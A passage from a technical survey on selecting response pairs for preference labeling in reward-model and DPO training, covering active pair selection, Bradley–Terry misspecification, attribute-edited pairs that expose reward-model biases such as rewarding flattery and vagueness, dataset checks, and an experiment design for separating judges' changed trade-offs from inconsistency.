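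Standard designs that shrink the widest interval would keep labeling the first pair. Zhao and Jun analyze a case with *d* unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small score gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed grows as *d*/ε² for the standard approach and as *d* + 1/ε² for theirs. With 15 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 1,500 and 115.

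On HH-RLHF, the method predicted held-out preferences better than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. One alternative, uncertainty sampling, always labels the pair closest to a tie. It eventually did about as well as the method on HH-RLHF, but it failed in a simulation where 40 of the 100 pairs were near-ties that differed along the same direction. It used its labels on those pairs and learned little about the other directions, so near-ties help only if they differ from each other in what they compare.

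*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model generates responses instead of choosing among existing ones. The current model writes both responses half the time. For the other half, one response comes from a version pushed slightly further from the starting model and the other from a version pulled slightly back toward it. DPO learns from errors in predicted win rates, but when two responses' scores are far apart, even a large error in the score barely changes the win rate. The exact form of the method compensates by drawing such pairs more often. It makes the ratio of pairs with a predicted gap of 2 to ties 2.4 times what it is under ordinary sampling.

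In one experiment, Feng and colleagues measured reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their method scored −12.30, compared with −13.68 for ordinary sampling. It matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, although each pair took 1.5 times as much computation to generate. A reward model supplied all the labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

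### When the assumed form is wrong

All three projects rely on the Bradley–Terry model in their main results, and most of their guarantees also require that the trained model can reproduce the true scores. Zhao and Jun further assume that score gaps are a linear function of known features. The labels in the PILAF experiments were constructed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, so those experiments can't show what happens when judges don't follow it. Han and colleagues still found gains in language-model experiments where the assumptions weren't guaranteed to hold. This is encouraging for training, but it doesn't show that the fitted weights were right.

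If the model's assumed form is wrong, the choice of pairs affects which errors it makes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates that a response with a perfect accuracy score of 10 beats a 7 only 57% of the time, while a 7 beats a 3 73% of the time. In log-odds, each point of accuracy adds 0.09 in the upper range and 0.25 in the lower one. An analyst who assumed a single weight would get the most precise estimate from pairs with a wide gap, such as 10 against 3, which implies 0.18 per point. That weight fits those pairs perfectly, so they would not reveal that its predictions of 63% for 10 against 7 and 67% for 7 against 3 are wrong.

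A simple safeguard is to draw some of the pairs, perhaps a fifth, at random from the whole pool. This makes each estimate slightly less precise but shows where the model fails.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Another way to isolate an attribute is to edit a response so that only that attribute changes. Verdicts on the original and the edited version then show the effect of that edit, for those prompts and at that quality level. They can't show how often the attribute determines the verdict between natural responses, which differ in many ways.

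Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three verdicts per pair. Reward models and language-model judges preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time.

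Edited and natural pairs also showed different human preferences. In 2,500 pairs of training data, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Preference correlated substantially more with structure in the edited pairs, and less with jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when it is the only thing that differs. Different prompts and hidden correlations in the natural pairs could also explain the change.

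An edit can also stand out for the wrong reason. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared nearly identical texts with more or fewer of the words that language models overuse. People chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when that version contained "nuanced", possibly because they noticed the word and disliked it.

Language models also make unrequested changes when they rewrite a response. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite a misspelled movie review so that it no longer began with a vowel. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but only because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. When they had it rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that many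 reward models also became less confident in their preferences when a response's wording changed but its meaning did not.

Rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effects on the reward are additive. It fails if, for example, a model adds a paragraph when making an answer warmer but doesn't remove one when making it colder. By rewriting twice, Reber and colleagues found that length affected several reward models' scores much less than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested.

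Automatic checks can catch some bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects rewrites that share too few words with the original, with stricter limits for mathematics and code, where a small edit can make an answer wrong. Human readers should still check a sample for fluency and factual changes.

Edits can also test explanations of a reward model's scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) added the behavior named in an explanation to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits moved the score as expected for only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations, and for at most 48% of explanations from models trained for the task. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. Some failures may come from poor edits, but a plausible explanation of why one response scored higher is weak evidence until someone tests it.

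Researchers can study trade-offs by editing two attributes to make four versions of each answer: accurate or flawed, and plain or formatted. Suppose the accurate version wins 73% of the time when formatting is equal, and the formatted version wins 62% when accuracy is equal. If the effects add in log-odds, an accurate, formatted answer should beat a flawed, plain one 82% of the time, and an accurate, plain answer should beat a flawed, formatted one 62% of the time. Different results would show that the value of one attribute depends on the other.

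Developers also train on edited pairs to correct a bias, and then need to retest the attributes they didn't target. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% this way, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting for length alone is most likely to shift training pressure toward flattery and expressions of confidence.

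### Checking a dataset step by step

As a first check, before anyone labels a pair, the analyst should record for each attribute how often the two responses differ, the standard deviation of the difference, and its correlation with differences on the other attributes. Feature discovery, described earlier, can add attributes that nobody thought to list. Estimating a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 pairs that differ on the attribute. If only 5% of pairs differ on it, the dataset needs about 7,700 pairs.

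The analyst should report the quality gap, spread and level using a different scorer from the one that selected the pairs. Suppose a pool has four responses, and the true scores and the selecting scorer's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will appear to lead the lowest-scoring one by 2.9 on average, but its true lead will average only half that.

After collecting the labels, the analyst can fit the weights of all measured attributes together, using the fixed units recommended earlier. The fit should allow for nonlinear effects, since an extra point of accuracy may matter less when the answers are already good.

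The fourth check is to fit the model on pairs with narrow gaps and predict the verdicts on pairs with wide ones, then do the reverse. Sorting pairs by their differences on the measured attributes is best, because sorting by overall quality changes how the attributes correlate, as shown earlier. Suppose judges follow the Bradley–Terry model but 5% of labels are careless mistakes. A fit on pairs with a true gap of 0.5 predicts that the better response wins 97% of the time at a gap of 4, when the real figure is 93%. A fit on the wide pairs predicts 58% for the narrow ones, when the real figure is 61%. Diminishing returns and relative thinking can produce the same pattern, so a failed prediction doesn't identify the cause. Inconsistent judging is the most likely cause if all the weights shrink by the same factor, but a change in their ratio suggests another cause.

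Finally, the analyst should reweight the pairs and see whether the ranking of responses or attributes changes. The new weights can favor narrow gaps, match the responses that users will actually see, or leave out one source model at a time. Each pair's weight is its desired frequency divided by its actual frequency. Large weights make the estimates less precise. If 5% of 10,000 pairs are trade-offs and the analyst reweights them to make up half the total, the estimates are only about as precise as those from 1,900 equally weighted pairs. The analyst should therefore compare any change in the ranking with the changes produced by randomly resampling prompts.

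### Separating changed trade-offs from changed decisiveness

None of these checks can prove that judges changed their trade-offs. Proving that requires the experiment outlined earlier, in which similar judges are randomly assigned to groups that see the same target pairs but different surrounding pairs. The surrounding pairs vary widely in accuracy for one group and widely in formatting for another. Adding a third group, whose surrounding pairs have the same averages but never differ in formatting, lets the experiment cover all four causes. The surrounding pairs use different prompts from the target pairs, so that no response acts as a decoy for a target pair.

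In each target pair, one response leads by one unit of accuracy and the other by two to six units of formatting. The formatting lead must vary because one can't tell a new trade-off from less careful judging with a single pair. The table shows how often the more accurate response wins for a judge who starts with weights of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for formatting.

| Other response's formatting lead | No change | Accuracy worth 3 units of formatting instead of 4 | Judges half as consistent |
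|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 5 | 38% | 27% | 44% |
| 6 | 27% | 18% | 38% |

With a formatting lead of 2, a new trade-off and inconsistency both give 62%. Across all five pairs, the new trade-off moves the break-even point, while inconsistency leaves it at 4 and pulls every verdict toward 50%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 38% on a single pair, at the 5% significance level, requires about 250 judges per group.

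The researchers would then compare the target verdicts with what each group's surrounding pairs suggest. Each cause predicts a different combination.

| Cause | Verdicts on target pairs | What the surrounding pairs show |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting never varies | Same in all groups | No estimate of formatting's weight in the third group |
| A wide difference hides the others | Same in all groups | Accuracy explains more verdicts where it varies more, but the true weights are equal |
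| The fitted model averages over its pairs | Same in all groups | Models fitted to different groups predict different verdicts on the target pairs |
| Judges change their trade-offs | Break-even point differs | Ratio of the weights differs, even with a model that fits well |

If trade-offs change, the direction of the change shows which theory fits. Focusing would raise the break-even point above 4 in the group that sees wide differences in accuracy, while relative thinking would lower it.

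Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Some judges in each group should see the target pairs first. Because the surrounding pairs can't have affected these judges yet, their verdicts should match across groups. Other judges should see examples of poor, typical and excellent answers before they start. If the effect disappears for them, the original judges were probably using the surrounding pairs to learn what a good answer looks like.
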